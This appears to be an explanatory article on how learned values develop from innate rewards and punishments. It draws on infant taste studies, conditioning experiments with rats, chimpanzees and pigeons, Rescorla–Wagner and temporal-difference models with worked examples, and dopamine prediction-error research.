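# How learned values are derived from innate rewards and punishments

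## What is a primary reward, and how does it differ from a value?

Animals and people respond to a few things from birth, such as sweetness, warmth, pain and nausea. They later come to care about many others, such as money, places, particular foods and particular people. Theories of learned value try to explain how experience builds on the first responses to produce the later ones.

A child likes the taste of sugar from the day she is born. At four, she also likes the shop that sells sweets, and she cheers up when she sees its street. Babies aren't born liking shops, so she must have learned to like this one, and that learning depended on her inborn liking for the taste of sugar.

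Researchers have produced a small version of this in the laboratory. In *The ontogeny of face recognition*, infants of 9 and 12 weeks spent time with a researcher, and some got a sweet taste, eye contact or both. Each mother then held her baby over her shoulder, facing the researcher and a stranger, while the experimenters recorded where the baby looked. Calm babies came to prefer the researcher's face only if they had received the sweet taste and eye contact together. Crying babies never formed the preference, even though the sweet taste and eye contact stopped their crying.

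A primary reward is an outcome, such as sweetness, that an agent is built to treat as good without having learned to. An agent is anything that acts and learns, whether a rat, a person or a computer program. A primary punishment is an outcome that an agent is built to treat as bad, such as pain or nausea. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, calls both of them innate incentives and gives the usual evolutionary explanation, which is that evolution made things attractive if approaching them helped a species survive and unpleasant if avoiding them did.

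### Evidence that some rewards are innate

The cleanest evidence comes from taste in newborns, who have had little time to learn. For *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities* (1983), researchers videotaped babies' faces as they tasted different solutions, then decoded the tapes double-blind. Some movements occurred with every solution, but others occurred consistently with one taste and became more frequent when that taste was stronger. Sugar tends to cause sucking, lip smacking and a relaxed face, while bitter solutions cause gaping.

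A facial expression alone is weak evidence of preference, because the brainstem largely controls these reactions and they could be reflexes that involve little or no preference. But *The Influence of Taste Liking* reports that newborns' sucking follows the same pattern, as does the amount they swallow, to some extent. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* adds that sucrose can activate the body's own opioid system, strongly enough that clinicians give babies a 24% solution to relieve pain during immunisations.

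An innate reward can be stronger in some people than in others. Ayres, Agranonik and colleagues (2012), in *Intrauterine Growth Restriction and the Fetal Programming of the Hedonic Response*, gave sugar solution or water to sixteen one-day-old preterm infants. The better a baby had grown in the womb, the stronger its response to the sugar in the first 15 seconds (a correlation of 0.86). The sample is too small for the exact figure to be reliable, but the result makes it plausible that conditions before birth affect how rewarding sweetness is. Rigoli allows that later experience can also change the worth of an innate incentive a great deal, though it probably cannot erase it.

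Every list of primary rewards and punishments includes food, water, sex and pain, but psychologists still disagree about what else to include beyond bodily needs. The psychologist Abraham Maslow added safety, belonging, self-esteem and several others in the 1940s, and Edward Deci and Richard Ryan later proposed competence, relatedness and autonomy. Rigoli finds support for at least two additions, social motives and curiosity.

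Very young children in every culture studied seek closeness and shared attention with adults, and help them unprompted. This suggests that social motives are innate, but adults have fed and warmed a child thousands of times before it first helps anyone, so it is hard to rule out that the child learned these motives through food and warmth. The face experiment is slight evidence against that explanation, since babies did not come to prefer a researcher who gave them sugar without eye contact.

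The case for curiosity as a primary reward seems stronger. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review older findings that, under certain conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, rats cross electrified grids to reach somewhere new, and monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Two facts count against Clark Hull's older theory that such behaviour is rewarding because it was earlier paired with food or relief from pain. Children explore very soon after birth, before many such pairings could have happened. Exploration also remains rewarding without further pairing, whereas a secondary reinforcer (a once-neutral thing that strengthens behaviour because it has been paired with a reward) loses its power unless the reward keeps following it.

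### Reward, value, liking and wanting

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from a numerical score, distinguishes "reward" from "value", though everyday speech uses the words almost interchangeably. Reward is the score for what is happening now. Value is a forecast of the reward still to come, with later reward given less weight, and a value function assigns this forecast to every state the agent might be in. Sotala (2016) explains in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that, intuitively, a state has high value if one can reliably get from it to states with high reward. A child standing in the doorway of a sweet shop isn't tasting anything sweet yet, but being there has high value because sugar is about a minute away.

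The forecast matters because primary rewards are rare. Most moments of a day contain no sugar and no pain, so an agent that used only its primary rewards would usually have nothing to guide its choices. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) describe how the learned value function fills those gaps. The agent chooses whatever moves it to a state of higher value, and primary rewards correct the forecasts when they arrive. They also insist that reward, in this sense, is always internal. When a child eats a toffee, the reward is the signal the child's nervous system produces on tasting it, not the toffee itself.

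Pleasure differs from both primary reward and value. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, separated "liking", which is close to how good a thing tastes or feels, from "wanting", which is closer to appetite or craving. Liking can be measured without a verbal report. In *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety*, Berridge (1991) inferred it from rats' facial and bodily reactions to sweet and bittersweet tastes. He tested the rats in several states of hunger and fullness because the worth of a food can change with bodily need.

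People usually want what they like, but some interventions suppress wanting without affecting liking, and others do the reverse. Rigoli reports, from the work of Robinson and Berridge, that people in late-stage addiction desire the drug intensely but get little pleasure from taking it. Wanting can also come before pleasure. Sotala cites rats that normally dislike intense salt but, when short of salt, start to want it before they have tasted it in that condition.

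Sotala and Rigoli differ on whether liking or wanting something should count as valuing it. Sotala leans towards liking, on the intuition that a craving without enjoyment is closer to a compulsion than to a value, but calls this a preliminary conjecture. Rigoli chooses wanting because it drives decisions. The choice affects how to interpret the evidence, because most animal experiments measure wanting, through what an animal will work for or approach. A rat that presses a lever for a reward does not necessarily enjoy it.

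Ends, which an agent values in themselves, also need to be distinguished from means, which it seeks because of what follows. One thing can be both, as in Rigoli's example of a person who runs for enjoyment and also for the health benefits. High value in the forecasting sense does not show whether something is a means or an end. The child might be eager to go to the shop only because she expects sweets, or the shop might by now appeal to her for its own sake, and on most days she would behave the same way in either case. To tell which is true, one would have to put her off sweets and see whether she still wanted to go.

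### How experience changes a value

Most experiments on learned value use one of two procedures. In one of them, classical conditioning, a signal such as a light comes before an outcome such as food, whatever the animal does. After enough pairings, the animal responds to the light itself, for instance by salivating.

In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does, such as when a rat presses a lever and food drops into a tray. The rat presses more often if pressing brings something good, and less often if it brings something bad.

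Surprise drives the learning in both, or so most modern theories hold. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, a philosophical article on the pleasant and unpleasant side of feelings, describes the process in words: if an outcome turns out better than expected, an error signal raises the value that the animal attaches to outcomes of that kind, and if it turns out worse, the value drops. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner had given classical conditioning a formula of this type in 1972. In a simplified form it reads:

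ΔV = α × (R − ΣV)

ΔV is the change in one cue's value after one pairing. R is the size of the reward, and ΣV is the summed value of all the cues present. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that error the animal corrects with each pairing.

Take a single cue, the shop's sign, with a starting value of 0, a learning rate of 0.3 and a reward of 1.

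| Pairing | Prediction error | Change in value | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Each visit closes 30% of the remaining gap, so learning is fast at first and then slows, and after ten visits the value is about 0.97. If the shop is out of sweets on the fourth visit, R is 0, the error is −0.66, and the sign's value falls to about 0.46.

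Because the formula sums the predictions of all the cues present, a cue gains value only if it accompanies some reward that the other cues don't already predict. Suppose that after those first three visits the owner hangs a bell on the door. The sign already predicts 0.66 of the reward, so only 0.34 is left as a surprise, and the bell gains about 0.10 on its first pairing, compared with 0.30 for the sign on its first. If the sign had predicted the sweets perfectly, the bell would have gained nothing, however often it rang just before them.

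Punishments enter the formula as negative values of R. Carruthers notes that the brain networks for good and bad feelings are largely distinct, so putting both on a single number line is convenient but probably too simple. A bigger problem is that the rule gives the change in a value after a reward arrives, but doesn't explain why sugar counts as a reward at all.

### Why evolution built in proxies

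According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), R is supplied by an engineer in artificial intelligence and by evolution in animals. But evolution selects for fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring and relatives an organism leaves. So why are babies born with a taste for sugar, rather than a single desire to leave descendants?

Part of the reason, according to Sotala, is that no organism can observe how its actions affect its lifetime fitness. To learn, it needs feedback it can detect, preferably soon after it acts. It can taste sweetness immediately, and sweet foods usually contain energy, while bitter ones are often poisonous, as *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited* notes. Both tastes are proxies that tracked fitness well enough in the past.

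Singh, Lewis and Barto turned this into a definition. Take an agent with a fixed way of learning, a range of environments it might be born into, and a measure of fitness F. Give the agent some reward function r, which assigns a reward to each situation it can be in. Drop it into an environment drawn at random, let it live and learn there, and record its whole life history h. Then score that history for fitness. The optimal reward function is the r that gives the highest average score over all the environments:

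optimal r = arg max E[F(h)]

The agent never sees F. It learns from r alone, and F only decides which r was worth having.

In their first experiment, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every time step on which the agent was not hungry. Thirst did not directly affect fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and some reward functions that made relief from thirst too attractive kept the agent drinking when it should have been eating.

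The experiment also shows that reward and value hold different kinds of information. Thirst was bad in every environment, so the search could build that into the reward function. The corner with the water changed from one environment to the next, so each agent had to learn it, and stored what it learned as value. For the same reason, a baby can be born liking sweetness but has to learn to like a particular shop.

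Curiosity can emerge in the same way. In the later paper by Singh and colleagues, an agent hunted for worms at the ends of three corridors and could see a worm only when standing on it. When the agent ate a worm, another appeared in a different corridor.

| Reward function | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps (mean) |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 1.09 |
| No reward, random movement | 60.51 |
| Best found: small weight on eating, large weight on actions not tried recently | 408.70 |

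The agent did worse when it was rewarded for exactly the outcome it was judged on than when it received no reward. It modeled food as staying where it had been before, so it got stuck, and a built-in reward for novelty got it moving again.

These are toy worlds, and the researchers chose which features a reward function could contain, including novelty. The result therefore shows that curiosity can help an agent, but not that animals acquired it this way. Proxy rewards help because real learners have short lives and a limited view of their surroundings. Singh and colleagues accept that a plain fitness reward would be enough for an agent with a long enough life, a stable world and a learning method sure to find the best behaviour.

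Innate rewards can fail outside the conditions that selected them. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for innate drives that would help a learning program solve small puzzles with keys and doors. The selected drives also helped on a puzzle that was not used in the search, though a hand-designed reward with events specific to that puzzle did much better (20 of 20 runs solved, against 4). Metoyer then retrained the program with one extra action, which set all its needs to zero and so gave it reward without any progress on the puzzle. On one puzzle, average success during training fell from 0.83 to 0.14. The shortcut had not existed during the search, so the search could not select against drives that were vulnerable to it. Addictive drugs are plausibly the human equivalent. Rigoli counts them as innate rewards because they produce euphoria in virtually everyone.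 They do so without supplying the food, safety or company that such feelings presumably evolved to track.

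## How does a neutral signal come to act as a reward?

The Rescorla–Wagner formula explains how a sweet shop's sign could come to predict sweets, but not whether a child would make an effort just to see the sign, even on a day when no sweets followed. If she would, the sign has become a secondary reinforcer.

Animal trainers rely on secondary reinforcers. A dog trainer first gives food after each click of a clicker, then uses the click to mark the exact moment the dog does something right. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* traces the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who found that a click he had paired with food could reinforce lever pressing even though the presses brought no food.

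### Why a new action is the better test

In 1938 B. R. Bugelski trained rats to press a bar for food from a feeder that clicked each time it dropped a pellet. He then stopped the food, but for some rats a press still set off the click. These rats pressed more times before giving up than the rats whose presses did nothing.

The click may have become rewarding. But it also made the foodless sessions more like the training sessions, so the rats that heard it may have taken longer to notice that anything had changed. Similarly, someone using an empty vending machine will probably put in more coins if it still whirrs after each one, even if they don't find the whirr rewarding.

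A new action gets round this problem, because an animal that has never earned food by an action can't be carrying on out of habit. The standard procedure, which *The amygdala* sets out in its glossary, goes roughly as follows:

1. The experimenter sounds a tone and then gives food, many times over, whatever the animal does.
2. Two levers appear. One produces the tone, the other produces nothing, and neither produces food.
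3. If the animal learns to press the tone lever more than the other, the tone is acting as a reinforcer.

Irving Saltzman ran an early test of this in a maze in 1949. His rats first found food in a distinctive box at the end of a straight runway. He then put them in a maze where one turn led to that box and the other to a different one, with no food in either. The rats still chose the turn that led to the familiar box more often than chance would predict.

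Rats will work a little for almost any light or sound, perhaps because novelty is rewarding. Comparison with a lever that does nothing can't rule this out, so careful experiments add a cue with no history of reward, or a group of animals that received the cue and the reward separately. *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience* included such a group of 31 rats when testing a cue for alcohol. In the first of four tests, the rats overall responded differently to the two nose-poke holes, but the researchers found no evidence of secondary reinforcement.

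Food cues give clearer results. *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* tested more than 1,500 rats, using a lever as the signal for food. When a rat poked one hole, the lever came back briefly, and the rats strongly preferred that hole to an inactive one. "Sign-trackers", which approach the signal during training, worked harder to see it than "goal-trackers", which go to the place where the food will arrive.

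All these tests weaken the effect they measure, because each time the signal appears without food, the animal unlearns some of the link between the two (extinction). A weak result might therefore only mean that the signal lost its value quickly.

### Chimpanzees that worked for tokens

Tokens are a closer model of money than a brief click is, because an animal can pick up a token, keep it and spend it later. John Wolfe published the best-known early experiments with tokens in 1936. Natural History's *Pick from the Past* describes how he trained six young chimpanzees at Yale to operate a specially built slot machine. They learned to work for poker chips that they could exchange for food.

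Wolfe also gave three of the chimpanzees a choice between yellow chips, which bought water, and black chips, which bought peanuts. He deprived them of food or water for 16 hours, switching between the two every two days. According to *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014), all three generally chose the chip for whichever they had been deprived of. The preference was stronger in other chimpanzees that had gone 24 hours without one and had just had their fill of the other.

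John Cowles (1937) tested whether chimpanzees could learn problems, such as which of two boxes to choose, when a correct choice earned only a token that they could exchange for food later. The chimpanzees learned, and tokens that could be exchanged for food worked better than ones that couldn't be exchanged for anything. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Cowles's work as evidence that chimpanzees respond to a token much as they do to food.

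Wolfe's choice test suggests that much of a token's value to a chimpanzee depends on what it can be exchanged for, since a thirsty animal had little use for a token exchangeable for peanuts. The comparisons that make tokens look as powerful as food also have a flaw. *Comparing the Reinforcing Efficacy of Tokens and Primary Reinforcers* (2020) points out that published studies of this kind kept the primary reinforcers in the token condition. A subject that can still exchange its tokens for food may be working indirectly for the food.

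Natural History's article also offers the best hint that trading may become rewarding in itself. It describes Trader, a monkey in a later experiment inspired by Wolfe's. Trader occasionally handed over green chips for bread, which he disliked and wouldn't eat, and sometimes offered yellow chips that bought nothing, usually just after a large helping of his favourite food. This is weak evidence, though, because it is an anecdote about one monkey in a popular magazine.

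Some writers took the chimpanzees' behaviour as a sign of higher mental processes, with the chip serving as a symbol. In a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, Skinner recalls conditioning a rat to behave similarly, to show that ordinary reinforcement could explain the behaviour. The rat's behaviour shows that a symbol isn't necessary, though a chimpanzee might still use one.

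### How value passes along a chain

A signal that becomes rewarding through food might in turn make another signal rewarding. Second-order conditioning tests this in two stages. Robert Rescorla (1980), whose experiment Rigoli describes, first showed animals a visual cue followed by food. He then played a tone followed by the visual cue, without food. The animals began to respond to the tone, although food had never followed it.

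The Rescorla–Wagner formula wrongly predicts that a signal with learned value will not act as a reward. Suppose the sweet shop's sign has a value of 0.66, and a child now walks down a new street to the sign on days when the shop has no sweets. The reward is 0 and the cues together predict 0.66. With a learning rate of 0.3, the formula changes the street's value by 0.3 × (0 − 0.66), or about −0.20, which means the child would come to dislike the street.

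To get the right answer, the sign's appearance has to count as good news in its own right. Temporal-difference learning, a later method, does this in a general way. A crude version is to use the sign's current value in place of the reward when updating the street, while the sign itself loses value because no sweets follow it:

| Walks without sweets | Value of the street | Value of the sign |
|---|---|---|
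| 0 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The street gains value without any sugar present, but it never reaches the sign's original value, and by the fourth walk it has started to lose value too. In this simple model, a long chain of learned values lasts only if it occasionally ends in a primary reward.

The order of learning also matters. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats first learned that cue A led to cue B, and only then that B led to food. They later pressed a lever more for B than for an unrewarded control cue, but no more for A than for A's own control. Knowing both links was apparently not enough to make A worth working for. In second-order conditioning, by contrast, B already has value when A is introduced.

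A signal that gained its value through another signal can keep that value after the other loses its own, but doesn't always. Rizley and Rescorla (1972) trained rats to fear one signal by pairing it with shock, and a second signal by pairing it with the first. They then presented the first signal alone until the fear faded, and the rats still feared the second. Debiec and colleagues (2006) also studied fear learned through a chain of signals, but found that extinguishing fear of the first signal weakened the response to the second.

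Rescorla measured how animals responded to a signal, not whether they would work to produce it, so his results also leave open whether the signal had become a reward. A rat may well react to a tone that it wouldn't press a lever to hear.

### Four kinds of pairing

A signal can be paired with the arrival or the absence of something good or bad. Rigoli, drawing on Nicholas Mackintosh's work on learning, distinguishes the four resulting cases.

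| During learning, the signal went with | It should become | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A reward arriving | An acquired reward | The sweet shop's sign |
| A punishment arriving | An acquired punishment | The whine of a dentist's drill |
| An expected punishment not arriving | An acquired reward | An all-clear siren |
| An expected reward not arriving | An acquired punishment | A "sold out" notice |

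The evidence is strongest for the first case, since it includes all the new-action tests with food. Rats have kept pressing for a food signal even after researchers made the food worthless to them, which suggests they wanted the signal for its own sake.

The second case also has good support. Killcross and colleagues (1997) found that rats avoid pressing a lever that produces a signal for shock. Pittig and colleagues (2014) found that people in a gambling task similarly avoided options whose payouts appeared with a cue they had earlier learned to associate with punishment. Rizley and Rescorla's work on fear chains suggests that a signal can stay unpleasant after the signal that first made it unpleasant has stopped causing fear.

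Fernando and colleagues (2014) found that animals prefer options that produce a signal for the absence of shock. Rigoli accepts this as support for the third case, but notes that nobody has yet shown that animals seek the signal for itself rather than because it predicts safety.

The fourth case rests largely on one experiment with pigeons. Bland and colleagues (2018) offered a choice between a signal for food and the same signal together with a second one that had previously accompanied the absence of food. The pigeons preferred the food signal alone. This fits the idea that the second signal had become unpleasant, but that signal may only have made food seem less likely, in which case the pigeons could have avoided it without disliking it.

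Rigoli also suggests a simpler reading of the table, in which the sign of the prediction error determines all four cases. A signal becomes an acquired reward if things turned out better than expected while the animal was learning about it, and an acquired punishment if they turned out worse. But this reading makes the weak evidence for the fourth case harder to explain, because a missing reward should turn a signal into an acquired punishment about as effectively as a delivered shock, after allowing for differences in size.

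### Are money and praise special?

In 1953 Skinner proposed that a signal becomes especially powerful if it has accompanied many kinds of reward. He called such signals generalised reinforcers, and his examples include money, attention and approval. A token that can be exchanged only for water is useless to someone who isn't thirsty, but people nearly always want something that money can buy.

Rigoli judges that experiments have given this claim "at best modest support". DeFulio and colleagues describe the effects in earlier laboratory experiments as weak and short-lived, possibly because the signal was brief and absent when the reward came. They ran a new experiment with six pigeons, using small lamps as tokens. A pigeon pecked one key to light lamps and another to start an exchange period, when it could turn off each lit lamp to get grain or water. Green tokens could be exchanged for food,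 red ones for water, and white ones for either.

Some of the results favoured Skinner. When thirsty pigeons could earn red or white tokens on the water side for one peck each, they earned more than three times as many white tokens as red ones, though individual birds varied a lot. Hungry pigeons stopped earning single-purpose tokens altogether when each one required 25 pecks. White tokens had to require up to 100 pecks each, in some cases, before the pigeons cut back on them by a similar amount.

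But in the experiment that varied how many pecks each token required, the birds showed no consistent preference when every token required one peck. They were also deprived of only one thing at a time and had free access to the other outside the sessions. The advantage Skinner had in mind for the white tokens depends on changing needs, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal it.

*Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers* (Tan and Hackenberg, 2015) compared the tokens more thoroughly, again in six pigeons. For the general-purpose tokens, the birds had to earn their daily food and water within the sessions.

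| Average result | Food token | General token | Water token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount earned at the lowest price (estimate from a fitted curve) | 721 | 1,009 | 91 |
| Price at which earning began to fall steeply (standardised units) | 331 | 215 | 99 |
| Most pecks made for one token | 280 | 207 | 214 |

The general tokens came first only when they took the fewest pecks to earn, and the differences in the last row could be due to chance. In direct choices, the pigeons preferred food tokens to general ones, and general ones to water tokens. This is odd if versatility adds value, because a general token could be exchanged for the same food. Part of the explanation may be that general tokens took an extra peck to exchange. The birds did use the flexibility sensibly, mostly exchanging general tokens for whatever the competing token couldn't provide. The general tokens were therefore good substitutes,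 but not exceptionally attractive.

The success of tokens with people also doesn't show that a token with many uses works better than a token with one. Teachers and therapists often run token economies, in which people earn tokens for particular behaviour and exchange them for treats or privileges. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* cites meta-analyses that found large effects in classrooms, along with an evaluation that declined to call the method a best practice because the underlying studies had methodological weaknesses. Another review found that only 18 of 96 published studies described their procedures fully enough to replicate. In any case, a class that works harder for exchangeable tokens shows only that tokens can motivate. *Token Reinforcement* (2023), a blog post from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, notes that research into the basic processes has lagged far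 behind the practice.

If children are born wanting closeness and attention from adults, approval may be partly a primary reward, and many pairings with other rewards wouldn't be needed to explain its power. Money is a clearer example of a learned reward. Rigoli has proposed that its value depends on the number of settings in which it predicts reward, so it should mean more to someone who spends it in several town markets than to someone who uses only one. He acknowledges that nobody has tested this systematically.

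### Rewards or signposts?

Some psychologists doubt that these signals have any value of their own. They think an animal may go out of its way to find a signal for food, but only because the signal helps it get the food.

Egger and Miller's 1962 experiment is the classic evidence that the information a signal gives about food affects how strongly it reinforces behavior. They gave rats two overlapping signals before food, one starting slightly before the other. The later signal was just as close to the food but added no information, because the earlier one already predicted it. When the rats could press a bar for one of the signals, the earlier one was the stronger reinforcer. In another group, the earlier signal sometimes appeared alone without food, so only the later one reliably predicted food, and the later one was the stronger reinforcer.

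Pairing with food is evidently not enough to make a signal reinforcing. Signals may still have value, however, because learning from prediction errors also depends on whether a signal provides new information. In the second group, the Rescorla–Wagner formula eventually drives the unreliable signal's value towards 0 and gives all the value to the reliable one. Explaining the first group's results requires a model that also tracks time within each trial. Both readings can therefore fit Egger and Miller's results.

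Edmund Fantino's delay-reduction theory, which he began developing in 1969, makes the role of information more exact. It holds that a signal's strength as a reinforcer depends on how much closer food is once the signal appears, compared with the usual wait:

strength depends on (T − t) / T

T is the average wait for food from the start of a trial, and t is the wait that remains once the signal comes on. A signal that appears 10 seconds before food scores 0.83 if the average wait is 60 seconds, but only 0.17 if it is 12. A signal's strength therefore depends on the average wait as well as on how soon food follows the signal. Fantino still treated signals as reinforcers, but his theory limits their value.

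In *Conditioned reinforcement and response strength*, Shahan (2010) argues that signposting, in which signals guide animals towards food, is a plausible alternative to the idea that signals strengthen behaviour as food does. If signals did strengthen behaviour, changing how often or how well they are delivered should change how firmly the behaviour resists disruption, but Shahan finds that it apparently doesn't. He also takes seriously the possibility that primary rewards work by signposting. An experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues, described in *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, gives some support to that possibility. After pigeons received food in one place, the next food was available only if they moved elsewhere, and they learned to move instead of repeating the response that had just produced food.

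Another line of evidence comes from animals that work to find out whether food is coming, even when they can't affect the outcome. A press might turn on one light if food is coming and another if it isn't. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* contrasts two explanations. Either information is rewarding in itself, or the light that signals food has become a secondary reinforcer. The difficulty with the second explanation is that the light that signals no food should also have become unpleasant and discouraged pressing. How serious this difficulty is depends on how unpleasant a signal of missing reward becomes, and of Rigoli's four cases, this is the one with the least evidence.

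Defenders of secondary reinforcement can cite many choice experiments. *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* reviews evidence that signals for reward maintain animals' choices, but treats it as an open question whether theories also need to include a preference for more frequent signals.

The differences between rats are also hard to explain by information alone. The lever predicted the same food equally well for sign-trackers and goal-trackers, yet sign-trackers worked harder to make the lever reappear. In the preconditioning experiment, cue A predicted food by way of B, but the rats still wouldn't work for it. Information alone also doesn't easily explain why a rat presses for a food signal after the food has become worthless, since the signal predicts something the rat no longer wants.

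## How does value pass back to events that came earlier?

A small child walks down the hallway into the kitchen, picks up a juice pouch and drinks. The juice is a primary reward, but it comes last, and any of the earlier events might have helped bring it about. If the child credited only the pouch, she would have no reason to go into the kitchen, but if she credited everything that came before the juice, she might start to value the socks she had on. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and *Correlates of reward-predictive value in learning-related hippocampal neural activity* describes temporal-difference learning as a method introduced to solve it.

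### The temporal-difference rule

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning because the Rescorla–Wagner formula ignores the timing of events within a trial. Under their rule, an agent doesn't wait for the final outcome before it learns. Each time it moves into a new situation, it compares its new forecast of reward with the one it held a moment earlier:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

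- s is the state the agent is leaving, such as being in the kitchen, and s′ is the state it enters next.
- V(s) is the agent's estimate of the future reward it can expect from s. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old estimate.
- r is the reward that arrives during the step, which is usually 0.
- α is the learning rate, as in the Rescorla–Wagner formula.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay.

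The whole bracket is the prediction error, often written δ. Rescorla and Wagner's error contained only the reward and the old prediction. The new term is γV(s′), the discounted value of the state the agent has just reached. Because of this term, reaching a promising state can make the error positive even before any reward arrives.

The juice example, which also appears in shard theory (a proposal about how human values form), illustrates the rule. Suppose the juice is worth 1, α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and every value starts at 0. The child updates each state's value as she leaves that state.

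| After trial | Hallway | Kitchen | Pouch in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first trial, only the pouch gains value, because the hallway and the kitchen lead to things that are still worth nothing. On the second, the child leaves the kitchen holding the pouch, which is now worth 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and half of that, 0.225, becomes the kitchen's value. The hallway first gains value on the third trial, because the kitchen it leads to is now worth something.

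The kitchen's gain on the second trial came entirely from the pouch's value, because r was 0 at that step. The pouch acted as a secondary reinforcer, as the sweet shop's sign did for the street that led to it. Even if the pouch were empty on the fourth trial, the kitchen's value would still rise from 0.45 to about 0.62, because the child updates that value when she picks up the pouch, before she finds it empty.

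The limiting values depend on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining worth for every extra step, so seven extra steps cut it to less than half. The child therefore ends up valuing the pouch more than the kitchen and the kitchen more than the hallway, although all three lead to the same juice. (Whether nearness in space matters apart from nearness in time is a separate question.)

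### Eligibility traces

Passing value back one step per trial is slow. If the juice were twenty steps away, the first step would gain nothing until the twentieth trial. Eligibility traces speed this up by keeping a fading record of the states the agent has recently visited. Each visit adds 1 to a state's trace, and at every later step the trace shrinks by a factor of γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how long the record lasts. Whenever a prediction error occurs, the agent updates every state in proportion to its trace:

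V(s) ← V(s) + α × δ × e(s)

where e(s) is the trace of state s. Suppose λ is 0.8, so that each trace shrinks by a factor of 0.72 per step. When the first juice arrives, the pouch's trace is 1, the kitchen's is 0.72 and the hallway's is about 0.52. The error is 1, so their values become 0.5, 0.36 and 0.26 after a single trial. Without traces, the hallway needs four trials to get to about the same value.

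In this example, the traces change how quickly the child reaches the final values, but not the values themselves. They also credit whatever else was present. If the doorbell rang while the child was in the hallway, the bell gains some value too, and it takes further experience to correct this. Traces that fade over seconds also can't explain how an animal learns to avoid a food that made it ill hours later.

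### Why nearness in time is not enough

Two experiments from the late 1960s showed that coming shortly before a reward is not enough for an event to gain value for an animal.

Leon Kamin first taught rats to fear a noise by following it with a shock. He then turned on a light together with the noise and gave the same shock. The light was as close in time to the shock as the noise was, but when Kamin later tested the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it, while rats that had only experienced the two signals together did fear it. Psychologists call this effect blocking. The Rescorla–Wagner formula explains it as it explains the sweet shop's bell, which gains no value if the sign already predicts the sweets perfectly.

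Robert Rescorla varied how often shocks came when a signal was absent. As Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, recount, animals that received shocks at the same rate with and without the signal did not freeze when it came on, even though shocks often followed it. Rescorla concluded that learning depends on contingency, the extent to which a signal changes the chance of the outcome. A common measure of it is:

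ΔP = P(outcome, given the signal) − P(outcome, given no signal)

If a shock follows 40% of tones and never comes otherwise, ΔP is 0.4. If extra shocks between tones make shock equally likely with or without the tone, ΔP falls to 0, even though the original shocks still follow the tone as closely as before. If shock is less likely with the tone than without it, ΔP is negative.

An animal could behave this way without calculating any probabilities. Rescorla and Wagner treated the surroundings, such as the experimental box, as one more signal. When shocks arrive between tones, the animal learns that the box predicts shock, and this blocks learning about the tone. Researchers still dispute this explanation. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* objects that models descended from Rescorla and Wagner's predict only associative strength, which can't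 be observed. Without a rule connecting associative strength to behaviour, these models can predict which of two animals will respond more, but not how much more.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

The best-known evidence that brains use something like the temporal-difference rule comes from dopamine, a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release. Wolfram Schultz recorded from such neurons in monkeys, and in 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that their activity looked like the error term δ. The juice example gives the same pattern:

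| Event | Prediction error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives with no warning | 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst of activity |
| A signal unexpectedly announces juice | Positive | Burst at the signal |
| Fully predicted juice arrives | 1 − 1 = 0 | Little change |
| Predicted juice fails to arrive | 0 − 1 = −1 | Dip below the usual rate |

A neuron that signaled only how good things were would respond to the juice every time. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that in a later, more demanding task with several steps, the response at each step matched the difference between the total of several future rewards and the monkey's earlier prediction of that total.

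Recordings alone can't show that the dopamine signal causes learning. *Heads for learning, tails for memory* cites Waelti and colleagues, who found that dopamine cells respond according to whether a stimulus provides new information, and Steinberg and colleagues, who found that artificially activating the dopamine system could cause an animal to associate a stimulus with reward. Steinberg's team used a blocking design, which includes a stage where rats normally don't learn about a redundant cue. When the team activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the reward arrived in that stage, the rats did learn about the cue.

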